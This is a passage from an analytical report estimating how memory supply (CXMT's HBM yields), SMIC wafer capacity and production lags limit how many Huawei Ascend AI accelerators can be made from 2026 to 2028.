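The I/O dies probably add nothing to the N+3 count, because Huawei tends to make them on cheaper processes. The original Ascend 910 had a separate 168 mm² I/O die, which TechInsights thinks came from a 12 nm or 16 nm process, and the Kunpeng 930 seems to follow the same pattern. The switches are harder to judge because their die size hasn't been published, but Huawei could also make them on an older process if it accepted higher power use.

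A reasonable allowance for the switches and one host processor per four accelerators is 25% more wafers. This would lower the 950's central figure from 15.5 to about 12.4 H100e per advanced wafer. The actual addition could be close to zero if Huawei uses stockpiled or older processors, or about 75% if it needs twice as many hosts and makes everything on N+3. The same host ratio would add only about 8% for the 910C, because each wafer yields fewer accelerators and so needs fewer hosts.

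## How memory supply limits the wafers that can be used

A wafer of Ascend 950 compute dies supplies 31 working accelerators in the central case, but only if there is enough memory to put beside them. Every accelerator needs compute dies, memory and time on a packaging line, so the scarcest of the three sets the output:

**working accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (good compute dies ÷ dies per accelerator), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) and (packages the lines can assemble)**

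Suppose SMIC finishes 10,000 wafers of Ascend 950 dies. In the central case, these yield 820,000 good dies, enough for 410,000 packages. If Huawei has 1.2 million HBM stacks and uses four in each 950DT, it can assemble only 300,000 packages, of which 225,000 work. The remaining 220,000 dies go into storage, and SMIC could have started about 2,700 fewer wafers without reducing Huawei's output. Chiam and colleagues likewise say that any 3 nm capacity phone makers give up at TSMC will become AI accelerators only if there is enough memory and packaging to match.

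Manufacturers can turn stored dies into accelerators later, as Huawei did with its stock of TSMC dies in 2024 and 2025, but they need memory that fits the chip. China's stockpile of foreign HBM is mostly 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation that suits the 910C but not the 950DT. The rule therefore applies to each type of chip separately.

There is good evidence that memory has been the scarcest input. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, but estimated that it could have made 1.175 million if it had had enough HBM for every available compute die. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM rather than on lithography machines or TSMC's services. The shortage continued into late 2026. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*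 (2026), Chinese chipmakers have struggled to get enough advanced memory to raise output, and Huawei and three other designers raised their prices by 20–50% as memory costs complicated their plans.

### How a stack is made

To make an HBM stack, the memory maker etches deep holes in several DRAM wafers and fills the holes with copper to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry power and signals between layers. It glues each wafer to a carrier for support, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, tests it, and cuts it into dies. It then stacks the good dies on a base die and joins them with tiny solder bumps.

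HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives a figure of 3,000 TSVs per layer for the eight-layer stacks of CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Each layer adds thousands of connections and another thin, fragile die, and a failure near the top can ruin all the good dies below. If each layer is added successfully with probability p, and failures are independent, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ.

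The same article splits CXMT's yield into 30% for making the DRAM dies and 70% for stacking them, with about 20% overall. Its wording is unclear, but the two figures do multiply to 21%. A 70% stacking yield over eight layers implies that each layer succeeds 95.6% of the time, which gives these results for other heights:

| Layers | Share of stacks that work | Good DRAM dies used per working stack |
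|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 4.8 |
| 8 | 70% | 11.4 |
| 12 | 59% | 20.5 |
| 16 | 49% | 32.7 |

A 12-layer stack holds 50% more memory than an eight-layer one but uses 79% more good dies. Testing dies before stacking them is even more important for memory than for compute. If CXMT stacked untested dies with a 30% yield, only about one eight-layer stack in 15,000 would have no bad dies.

### CXMT's yield in late 2026

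CXMT has moved quickly to HBM3E, the generation that accounts for most HBM revenue worldwide. In August 2026 it began risk production (trial runs before the process is fully proven). The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggested mass production could follow in 2027. In late October, Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months and put the yield at 20–30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader.

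The most recent estimates of CXMT's HBM3E yield differ. Morgan Stanley said on 5 December that CXMT had started mass production in November at a yield of about 40%, according to 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. Two days earlier, Nomura had estimated about 25% after final testing. The banks may be measuring yield at different stages. If 40% of the DRAM dies work and 62% of the stacks made from them pass their final test, the overall yield is 25%. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* gives the same final yield for CXMT's older eight-layer HBM3, so 25% is the best single figure for now.

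CXMT's HBM yield may rise fast. According to 장, some in the Chinese industry expect it to reach 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly had yields of only 10–20% when they began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024. But those two companies had unrestricted access to equipment, and CXMT doesn't. Patel and colleagues consider the controls on the newest bonding machines a minor obstacle, because older machines can do the job more slowly, and CXMT can still buy TSV-making equipment from Japan.

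Even CXMT stacks that pass their tests may be slower than their HBM3E label suggests. One of Reuters' sources said that they performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. A 950DT needs 1 TB/s from each of its four stacks to reach its rated 4 TB/s. HBM3E nominally provides about 1.2 TB/s, but the original HBM3 standard provides only about 0.8 TB/s. If CXMT's stacks run at the lower speed, Huawei will have to accept less bandwidth or use only the fastest stacks, which would reduce the usable yield.

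### From DRAM wafers to accelerators

The 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, for a total of 128 GB. The 950DT uses four stacks and comes in 144 GB and 96 GB versions with the same bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that the 96 GB version has four eight-layer stacks of 24 GB each instead of four 12-layer stacks of 36 GB each. A dead stack in a 144 GB chip can't explain the smaller version, because the chip would still have 108 GB and its bandwidth would drop to 3 TB/s.

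If a DRAM die has the same 11 × 11 mm footprint as an HBM stack, a wafer holds 524 dies by the gross-die formula. At a 30% yield, 157 of them work, enough for 19 or 20 eight-layer stacks. About 14 of those stacks survive assembly. At the central packaging yield of 75%, they supply enough memory for 2.6 working 950DTs or 1.3 working 910Cs.

The next table gives the result for a range of overall yields. The last column shows the number of DRAM wafers needed to supply the 41 packages that one wafer of 950 compute dies fills in the central case.

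| Overall HBM yield | Basis | Working stacks per DRAM wafer | Working 950DTs per DRAM wafer | DRAM wafers per compute wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Low end of Reuters' range | 13 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | Nomura | 16 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 40% | Morgan Stanley | 26 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 70% | SK Hynix | 46 | 8.6 | 3.6 |

At CXMT's likely yield, China needs ten wafers of HBM for each wafer of 950DT compute dies. Systems built on Nvidia's Rubin need about three DRAM wafers per 3 nm wafer, close to the ratio for the 950DT at SK Hynix's yield. The size of CXMT's dies is uncertain. If its less advanced process makes them 150 mm² instead of 121 mm², each wafer holds 20% fewer dies and China needs about 12.5 HBM wafers per compute wafer.

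### The foreign stockpile

Until 2026, Huawei depended mainly on foreign memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took full effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million between 2 December 2024, when the US announced the controls, and the compliance deadline on 31 December. The whole stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

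Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of it, or 10.4 million stacks, and that 80% of packages worked. Huawei then used about 1.5 million stacks for 300,000 910Bs and 6.1 million for 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. That left 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because Huawei used HBM smuggled in 2025 in place of some of the stockpile that year. Making these 430,000 910Cs would use up the stockpile, so from 2027 Huawei would depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can still get from abroad.

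### How many logic wafers Chinese HBM supports

SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses in its model, put CXMT's wafer starts for HBM at about 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. The 2026 figure is below the 2025 output of Micron, the smallest of the three leading suppliers. *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026) puts that output at 40,000–50,000 HBM wafers a month and reports that Micron plans to add as many as 60,000 by the end of 2026.

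Epoch AI treats the estimates as rates that CXMT reaches at the end of each year, and allows five months between starting a DRAM wafer and finishing an accelerator. Accelerators finished in 2026 therefore use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT began 2025 with no HBM production and its production then grew steadily from one year-end rate to the next, it started about 106,000 HBM wafers in that period. Multiplying 30,000 wafers per month by twelve gives 360,000, which greatly overstates the supply for 2026.

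Other Chinese chip designers take some of that output, and Epoch AI assigns 75% of it to Huawei in 2026. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. The two supplies together equal about 90,000 wafers. With an overall HBM yield of 20% and a packaging yield of 80%, that would be enough for about 236,000 950DTs. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, although the steady growth is a guess and the yields in its model may differ.

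Some of the evidence from late 2026 would raise this estimate, and some would lower it. A 25% HBM yield would raise it to about 295,000. But HBM3E wafers started in November can't become accelerators before about April 2027, so the 2026 chips have to rely on HBM3 or on the trial runs. 장 also reports that the opening of CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from the middle of the year to the end. The delay matters less if Chinese packaging firms can do the stacking, and JCET and Tongfu are both building capacity for it. On balance, 240,000 is a reasonable estimate of the memory supply, but some of those accelerators may arrive in 2027.

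In the central case, 240,000 950DTs need about 7,700 wafers of compute dies over the year, or between 5,100 and 12,000 in the high and low cases. For a fixed supply of memory stacks, a better packaging yield would give Huawei more working accelerators but would not let it use more compute wafers, because a failed package uses up the same parts as a working one.

The table extends the same calculation to later years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028 as other designers grow. The table assumes that Huawei puts all of its Chinese HBM into 96 GB 950DTs and that 75% of packages work.

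| Accelerators finished in | HBM wafers for Huawei | 950DTs at 25% HBM yield | Compute wafers needed | 950DTs at 50% HBM yield | Compute wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90,000 | 280,000 | 8,900 | – | – |
| 2027 | 310,000 | 950,000 | 31,000 | 1.9 million | 61,000 |
| 2028 | 540,000 | 1.7 million | 54,000 | 3.3 million | 108,000 |

The number of useful compute wafers could thus grow six- to twelvefold in two years. These figures are scenarios, since Huawei will have moved to newer chips by 2028, and the same HBM supply would equip fewer compute wafers if each chip used more memory.

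CXMT has plenty of DRAM wafers that it could switch to HBM. SemiAnalysis' estimates imply that HBM will take only 8.6% of its capacity in 2026 and 20% in 2028. When CXMT's total capacity was a bit over 250,000 wafers a month, Patel and colleagues thought that less than half of it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. That is about right even at a 25% yield, since 125,000 wafers a month would give roughly 25 million stacks a year. However, CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary DRAM lines. It also gives up a lot of profit when it moves wafers to HBM, unless Huawei or the government makes up the difference. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, whose profit margins now match or exceed those of HBM. CXMT's gross margin reached 87% in the second quarter of 2026, according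 to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026).

### Using ordinary DRAM

Huawei's main way around the shortage is the 950PR, which has 128 GB of memory but probably no HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, or perhaps a custom design by CXMT. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large volumes. Ma reports that in September 2026 it announced two 24-gigabit LPDDR5X chips and the start of mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM platform. If ordinary DRAM takes a third as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as HBM, the capacity needed for the 96 GB in one 950DT could supply the memory for at least two 950PRs.

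The 950PR's disadvantage is its bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, which is half that of the 910C and 40% of the 950DT's. To generate text, a chip has to read the language model's weights again for every token, or piece of a word. A chip that holds 80 GB of weights needs 50 ms to read them at 1.6 TB/s and 20 ms at 4 TB/s, so a 950PR could produce at most 20 tokens a second for each user, compared with 50 for a 950DT. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each read of the weights for all of them, but it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, called the key-value cache.

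Memory bandwidth limits prefill much less because the chip processes many of a prompt's tokens together. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte and is used in two operations per token. The 950PR can do about 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs about 310 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. The 950DT needs about 125. Long prompts easily exceed both numbers, though the threshold is higher for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network.

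Chips with LPDDR or similar memory can be useful for leading language models if an operator runs prefill on them and text generation on other chips. Patel and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic in dismissing such memory as unsuitable for these models, whether for large-scale deployment or for modern reinforcement learning. But the 950PRs must still be paired with chips that have fast memory, so a shortage of 950DTs and 910Cs limits how much useful work the 950PRs can do.

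Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026, about half of Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million accelerators. Their compute dies would take about 24,000 wafers in the central case, three times as many as the 950DTs with Chinese HBM would need. HBM doesn't limit production of the 950PR, whose scarcest input could be SMIC's wafers, packaging or ordinary DRAM.

### Putting less memory on each chip

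Choosing the 96 GB version of the 950DT over the 144 GB one also lets a given number of good DRAM dies support 79% more chips, at the layer yield calculated above. The 96 GB version uses a third fewer DRAM layers, and its shorter stacks fail less often. Bandwidth stays the same because the number of stacks doesn't change. With less memory per chip, however, operators must spread large models over more chips, and each chip has less room for key-value caches.

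Even Nvidia is considering using less memory per chip. Early reports put the memory of its future Rubin Ultra at 1 TB, but Epoch AI cites more recent reporting that the company is exploring versions with as little as 192 GB.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM will support 80,000 950DTs in 2026, a third as many as Chinese HBM will support. Making these chips would take about 2,600 compute wafers. The estimate is highly speculative because Epoch AI inferred the volume of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Reuters' sources said memory bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. If the real price was $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory.

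Larger volumes of smuggled HBM would soon become conspicuous. Epoch AI considers an extreme scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. This would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, which is still only 11% of Nvidia's.

### When the shortage moves back to SMIC

Huawei could also add more compute dies to each package without adding memory. In 2026, Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's. To match that with its current dies, Huawei would need five or six in each 950DT instead of two. The HBM for 240,000 accelerators would then support about 320,000 H100e instead of 120,000 if packaging yield stayed the same, but yield would probably fall because larger packages have more parts that can fail. The chips would also have less memory bandwidth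 per unit of compute, so the gain would be greater for prefill than for generating text.

Each gigabyte saved this way requires more logic. Epoch AI points out that the bottleneck could then move from memory to SMIC's wafers. In 2026, the number of compute wafers needed for the Chinese-HBM 950DTs would rise from 7,700 to about 21,000. In the 2028 scenario with a 50% HBM yield, it would rise from 108,000 to about 290,000, and SMIC would have to make those wafers while also producing phone processors and other designers' AI chips.

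## From a yearly wafer total to wafer starts per month

In the central case a wafer yields 31 working Ascend 950s, so the 2 million needed for a cluster of 1 million H100e (target B) take about 64,500 wafers. Spread over a year, that is about 5,400 wspm. But a fab that began starting 5,400 wafers a month today would supply little more than half of the cluster's chips within a year, because it would scrap some wafers and those started in the last five months or so would still be in production. Capacity figures can also overstate a year's output, because they often give the rate a growing fab reaches in December, which is higher than its average for the year.

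### Wafers lost in production

Processing errors are one reason that line yield, the share of wafers that survive production, falls below 100%. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) gives skipped steps, repeated steps, wrong recipes and badly adjusted equipment as examples. Inspections catch some of these errors during production. An electrical test catches others just before wafers leave the fab, when a bad wafer has used almost as much machine time as a good one.

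Chipmakers rarely publish line yields, and there is no figure for SMIC's advanced lines. A range of 90% to 98%, with 95% in the middle, is an assumption. It has this effect on target B:

| Line yield | Wafer starts for 64,500 finished wafers | Per month over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 65,800 | 5,500 |
| 95% | 67,900 | 5,700 |
| 90% | 71,700 | 6,000 |

Even a 95% line yield requires that the average step in a 1,000-step process ruin only about one wafer in 20,000. If repeated patterning raised the number of steps to 1,400 and each step were equally reliable, line yield would fall to 93%.

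Line yield can also drop suddenly. In early 2025, an incident during annual maintenance made some of SMIC's processing less accurate, and newly installed machines had faults, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*. US rules prevent American toolmakers from servicing their advanced machines in China, so SMIC's own engineers have to do some of the maintenance. The problems lasted more than a month in the first quarter and reduced sales in the second. Bloomberg Law's *China's Top Chipmaker SMIC Warns Production Issues Hit Sales* (2025) reports that SMIC expected second-quarter sales to fall by 4–6%, instead of rising by about 8% as projected. Sales would then be 11–13% below projections. This shortfall covers all of SMIC's products and doesn't separate scrapped wafers from failed dies, so it can't be converted into a line yield, but it suggests that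 the loss in a bad quarter can exceed the whole range in the table.

Correcting for line losses may count the same loss twice. Die yield normally covers only wafers that reach the final die test. If the SMIC yields reported in the press are good dies per wafer started, they already include line losses, and the correction should be left out. Either way, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty about die yield.

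### Months in the fab

Engineers usually estimate cycle time, the time a wafer spends in the fab, by multiplying the number of mask layers by the average number of days per layer. Semiconductor Engineering's 2017 article *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and 0.8 days for the best fabs. It forecasts 80 to 85 layers at 7 nm and about 100 at 5 nm without EUV. EmbeddedRelated compares several published figures, including 1.5 days per layer from GlobalFoundries' chief technology officer and 1.5 to 2 days from a Qualcomm engineer, and estimates 1 to 2 days, with the upper part of the range more likely.

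Estimates of the layer count also vary. For TSMC's original 7 nm process, SemiWiki puts it at 78, WikiChip at about 87, and AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* at 90 to 95. WikiChip estimates that TSMC's 5 nm process needs about 81 masks with EUV and would have needed about 115 without it. SMIC's N+3 probably needs between 85 and 115, since its density is close to that of TSMC's 7 nm family but it doesn't use EUV, which would reduce the number of masks.

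| Mask layers | At 1 day per layer | At 1.5 days | At 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2.8 months | 4.2 months | 5.6 months |
| 100 | 3.3 months | 4.9 months | 6.6 months |
| 115 | 3.8 months | 5.7 months | 7.6 months |

Advanced wafers take 14 to 20 weeks to make, or 3.2 to 4.6 months, according to the US Semiconductor Industry Association, as quoted by EmbeddedRelated. SMIC is probably at the slow end of that range or beyond it, because cycle times are longest when a process is new, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and SMIC has been making large dies on N+3 only since early 2026.

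The layer count also leaves out some of the work in multiple patterning. Printing a layer with two masks repeats the whole cycle of exposure and etching, which roughly doubles the time for that layer. Pattern doubling with deposited films takes less time because it needs only one exposure, but its extra deposition and etching steps don't add a mask to the count. A layer that uses two rounds of doubling and three further masks to cut the lines can take 60 operations. An ASML executive told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could shorten production at 7 nm by at least a month. ASML sells the EUV machines, but the claim is plausible because one EUV exposure replaces many steps.

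Most of a wafer's time in the fab is spent waiting. Wafers travel in lots of 25, and each lot queues for one machine after another. In the simplest queueing model, with one machine and random arrivals and processing times, the average wait is:

**wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)**

Here u is the share of time the machine is busy. The wait is four times the processing time at 80% utilisation, nine times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. Waits in real fabs are much shorter, because fabs have many similar machines and schedule lots carefully, but they also lengthen steeply as a fab fills up. SMIC's company-wide utilisation was 89.6% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC could shorten its cycle time by starting fewer wafers, but a foundry with more orders than capacity has little reason to do that.

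### Little's law

A long cycle time doesn't reduce the output of a fab that is running steadily. If 10,000 wafers enter each month and none are scrapped, 10,000 leave each month, whether each one takes three months or six. The difference is in the number of unfinished wafers, which Little's law gives:

**wafers in progress = starts per month × months in production**

Semiconductor Engineering's example is a fab with 12,000 lots in progress that handles 4,000 lots a month, so its cycle time is three months. A fab that starts 45,000 wafers a month and takes four months over each has 180,000 in progress. If a more complicated process raises the cycle time to five months, that number grows to 225,000. The additional 45,000 wafers have to accumulate on the line, so during the change the fab ships a month's worth of wafers fewer than it starts. After that its monthly output returns to the old level,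 provided the machines can still handle 45,000 starts. (The extra machine time that N+3 takes per wafer is a separate loss, and a lasting one.)

The law applies to averages over a steady period. While a fab is expanding, wafers leaving the line reflect the lower start rate of several months earlier.

### From wafer start to finished accelerator

After the fab finishes a wafer, testing and packaging take more time. Epoch AI has published several estimates of these delays, but they start at different points in production. It uses five months for Huawei's Ascends and 8 to 16 weeks for American designers' chips, which doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese accelerators take about twice as long to make as TSMC's.

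| Estimate | Lag | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM in Ascends | 5 months | Memory wafer enters the fab | Accelerator is finished |
| TSMC logic, quarterly estimates | 10 weeks (range 8–14) | Logic wafer is complete | Accelerator ships |
| TSMC logic, annual estimate | 16 weeks | Logic die is "fabricated" | Accelerator ships |
| TSMC packaging | 8 weeks (range 6–10) | Chip enters packaging | Accelerator ships |

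Epoch AI's quarterly estimates measure time from wafer completion because they count finished wafers, not wafer starts. The 16 weeks in its annual estimate can't begin at wafer start either. If the last 10 weeks are testing, packaging and delivery, only six remain for fabrication, which takes at least 12.

A fair comparison must include time in the fab. An advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks there and another 10 weeks pass before shipment, so a TSMC accelerator takes 24 to 30 weeks in total, or 5.5 to 7 months. That is longer than the five months Epoch AI allows for Chinese memory. Epoch AI doesn't give a lag for SMIC's logic wafers, but five months is probably too short because SMIC needs more steps than TSMC and has less experience with large packages. Seven months is a reasonable cautious figure. The examples below use both five and seven months.

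### Year-end capacity and a year's output

Suppose a fab's capacity rises evenly from 45,000 wspm at the start of a year to 60,000 at the end, which is in line with some estimates for SMIC's advanced lines. Its average capacity is 52,500 wspm, so it would start 630,000 wafers that year if fully used. Multiplying the year-end figure by twelve would overstate the total as 720,000.

Not all of those become accelerators in the same year. With a five-month lag, as in the memory calculation, the year's accelerators come from wafers started between the previous August and July. If capacity had been growing at the same pace before January, the average start rate over that period is:

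**average rate = rate on 1 January + yearly increase × (½ − lag in years)**

For a five-month lag, this gives 45,000 + 15,000 × 1/12, or 46,250 wspm, which is 555,000 wafers over the twelve months. If capacity had stayed at 45,000 until January, the total would be about 571,000.

| Method | Wafers | Overstatement if year-end × 12 is used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end capacity × 12 | 720,000 | – |
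| Wafers started in the year | 630,000 | 14% |
| Wafers behind the year's accelerators, 5-month lag | 555,000 | 30% |
| Wafers behind the year's accelerators, 7-month lag | 525,000 | 37% |

The same formula works for TSMC's packaging lines, whose capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. With the midpoints of these ranges and an eight-week lag, the formula gives 585,000 wafers for the accelerators shipped in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 580,000 to 625,000. Multiplying the midpoint of the end-of-2025 range by twelve would give 840,000.

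Faster growth makes the error larger. *Moore's Law Slowing?* (McLellan, 2016) describes how TSMC could take a new process from nothing to 60,000 wafers a month in a single quarter. TSMC would process about 90,000 wafers in that quarter and 180,000 in each later quarter, so the final rate overstates the first quarter's production by a factor of two. At 7 nm-class cycle times, few if any of the first 90,000 wafers would be finished before the quarter ended.

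CXMT's HBM production is the most extreme case in the Ascend supply chain, because its monthly starts were expected to grow sixfold during 2026. Epoch AI says its estimate of 2026 Ascend output from Chinese HBM fell by a factor of four when it treated the forecasts as year-end rates and added the five-month lag. Without these two adjustments, its forecast of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs would have been about 960,000. The steady growth assumed earlier for CXMT gives a slightly smaller factor of 3.4, the product of 1.7 from using the year's average and 2.0 from the lag. A factor of four would fit if CXMT had started hardly any HBM wafers before the end of 2025.

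The two adjustments reduce SMIC's logic wafer total by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4, because its capacity grows by a third over the year in the example. An estimate that skips them can still include 165,000 to 195,000 SMIC wafers that haven't yet become accelerators, 2.5 to 3 times as many as target B needs.

New capacity may also produce less than its nominal rate at first, as with SMIC's faulty new machines in 2025. Tom's Hardware attributes such faults to rushed deliveries, in which toolmakers skip the usual practice of assembling and testing a machine before shipping it. A fab that has machines for 60,000 wafers a month installed in December may therefore need some months before it can use them all properly.

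### How a deadline changes the monthly rate

A cluster has a delivery date, so its monthly wafer requirement depends on how much time the fab has. Target B's 64,500 wafers come to about 5,400 a month over twelve months of production and 10,750 over six. But the fab can't use all the time before the deadline, because wafers started near the end won't be ready. For a new order, the requirement is:

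**starts per month = finished wafers ÷ line yield ÷ (months until the deadline − lag in months)**

With 95% line yield, target B requires the following starts per month:

| Months from order to deadline | Ignoring the lag | 5-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11,300 | 67,900 | Impossible |
| 12 | 5,700 | 9,700 | 13,600 |
| 18 | 3,800 | 5,200 | 6,200 |
| 24 | 2,800 | 3,600 | 4,000 |

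The lag raises the requirement by 70–140% for a one-year deadline, far more than any plausible line loss would, and by 26–41% for a two-year deadline. With a five-month lag, a fab filling a six-month order would have to start all the wafers in the first month, which would take more than the 60,000 wspm in the earlier example.

Huawei can meet a shorter deadline if it has a die bank, which is a stock of finished dies. EmbeddedRelated quotes one maker of much simpler chips that could turn stored dies into finished products in three weeks or less. An accelerator takes longer, about ten weeks at TSMC's pace. In the earlier example, a memory shortage left 220,000 good Ascend 950 dies from SMIC unused. If enough memory arrived, these would make 82,500 working accelerators without any new wafers. Wafers already in progress also shorten the wait if Huawei can reassign them from another customer or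 product that uses the same die.

Target C, an annual output equal to Nvidia's, needs a different calculation because it is a continuing rate of production. Once the line is full, the required wafer starts per month equal the yearly number of finished wafers divided by line yield and by twelve. The lag affects only how early the fab must reach that rate. To match a full calendar year of Nvidia's output, SMIC would have to reach it between five and seven months before the year began.

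## How much advanced-node capacity SMIC has

SMIC doesn't say how many 7 nm-class wafers it can start each month. Outside estimates for the start of 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000. The difference matters because Huawei's phone processors alone may take about 9,000. SMIC does publish its total capacity, utilisation and revenue, which rule out some combinations of output and price.

### What SMIC publishes

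SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, up 34% from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). It had capacity for 1,116,800 wafers a month and ran at 97.3% utilisation. It shipped 3.03 million wafers that quarter, up from 2.50 million a year earlier, according to 文's *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (2026).

All these wafer counts are in 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, and SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) converts at that rate. Total capacity is therefore equivalent to about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month, but part of that is in older 8-inch fabs, which can't make advanced chips. Reported capacity rose by 18,250 in the second quarter, or about 8,100 12-inch wafers, which is close to the figure of approximately 8,000 that AnySilicon attributes to management.

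SMIC's filings don't give a figure for 7 nm-class wafers. In its second-quarter results, SMIC (2026) split wafer revenue by application and wafer size, but not by process. The applications are smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connectivity, and industrial and automotive, with no separate category for AI accelerators. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC doesn't describe any of its facilities as advanced (*China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*).

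The AI demand SMIC describes is mostly for chips other than AI processors. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the unexpectedly strong third quarter to AI-related demand for specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which manage power. A brokerage note, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), adds that SMIC moved capacity to these products from phone chips and some consumer chips. Foundries can make most of these products on mature processes, so SMIC's good quarter is weak evidence of more Ascend wafers.

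The published total may also miss some capacity. SMIC put $958 million into associated companies in the second quarter and $1.31 billion in the third, and 凤凰网 notes that SMIC didn't name the recipients. Some of SMIC's associates are investment funds. If other associates own fabs, SMIC's total probably leaves out their wafers.

### Outside estimates

The estimates come from industry sources, banks and equipment analysts. CSIS collected figures from industry sources for the scanners SMIC owned and for its 7 nm target. SemiWiki quotes the scanner figure, and Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes the target. The National (2025) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies. Patel and colleagues give a forecast through 2027 that they call conservative. Nikkei Asia's figures come from people briefed on China's expansion plans, and TrendForce's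 *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) dates the Nikkei report to February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes a client note from the bank UBS.

| Source | Date | Covers | Nodes | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | December 2024 | SMIC | 14 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm | Scanners for 85,000 |
| CSIS | March 2025 | SMIC | 7 nm | Target of 50,000 by end of 2025 |
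| Jefferies | June 2025 | SMIC | "Advanced node" | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC | 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | All of China | 7 nm and 5 nm-class | Under 20,000; aim of 100,000 in one to two years and 500,000 more by 2030 |
| UBS | Early 2026 | Several Chinese fabs | "Advanced", possibly from 28 nm down | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 in 2026; target of 150,000–160,000 by end of 2027 |

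None of these figures is more recent than early 2026. Commentators writing in the second half of the year agree that 7 nm-class wafers are scarce, but don't say how many are available. Liang and Li counted 15 chip designers competing for SMIC's lines in July.

Nikkei Asia doesn't say whether its wafer figures are monthly. Tom's Hardware reads them as monthly, which must be right, because fewer than 20,000 wafers a year would be under 1,700 a month, too few even for Huawei's phones.

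### Why the estimates differ

Some estimates start from equipment. An analyst counts the scanners a fab has bought and works out how many wafers they can expose:

**wafers per month = scanners × exposures per scanner per month ÷ exposures per wafer**

The 85,000 wafers in the CSIS estimate shouldn't be read as 7 nm capacity, because a 7 nm-class wafer needs more scanner exposures than a 14 nm wafer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an immersion scanner, the most capable kind of DUV machine, exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, which gives about 117,000 exposures a month. If a 14 nm wafer needs 20 of these exposures and a 7 nm-class wafer needs 35, one scanner supports about 5,800 wafers a month at 14 nm or 3,300 at 7 nm. Under these assumptions, scanners that can handle 85,000 wafers at 14 nm could handle only about 49,000 at 7 nm.

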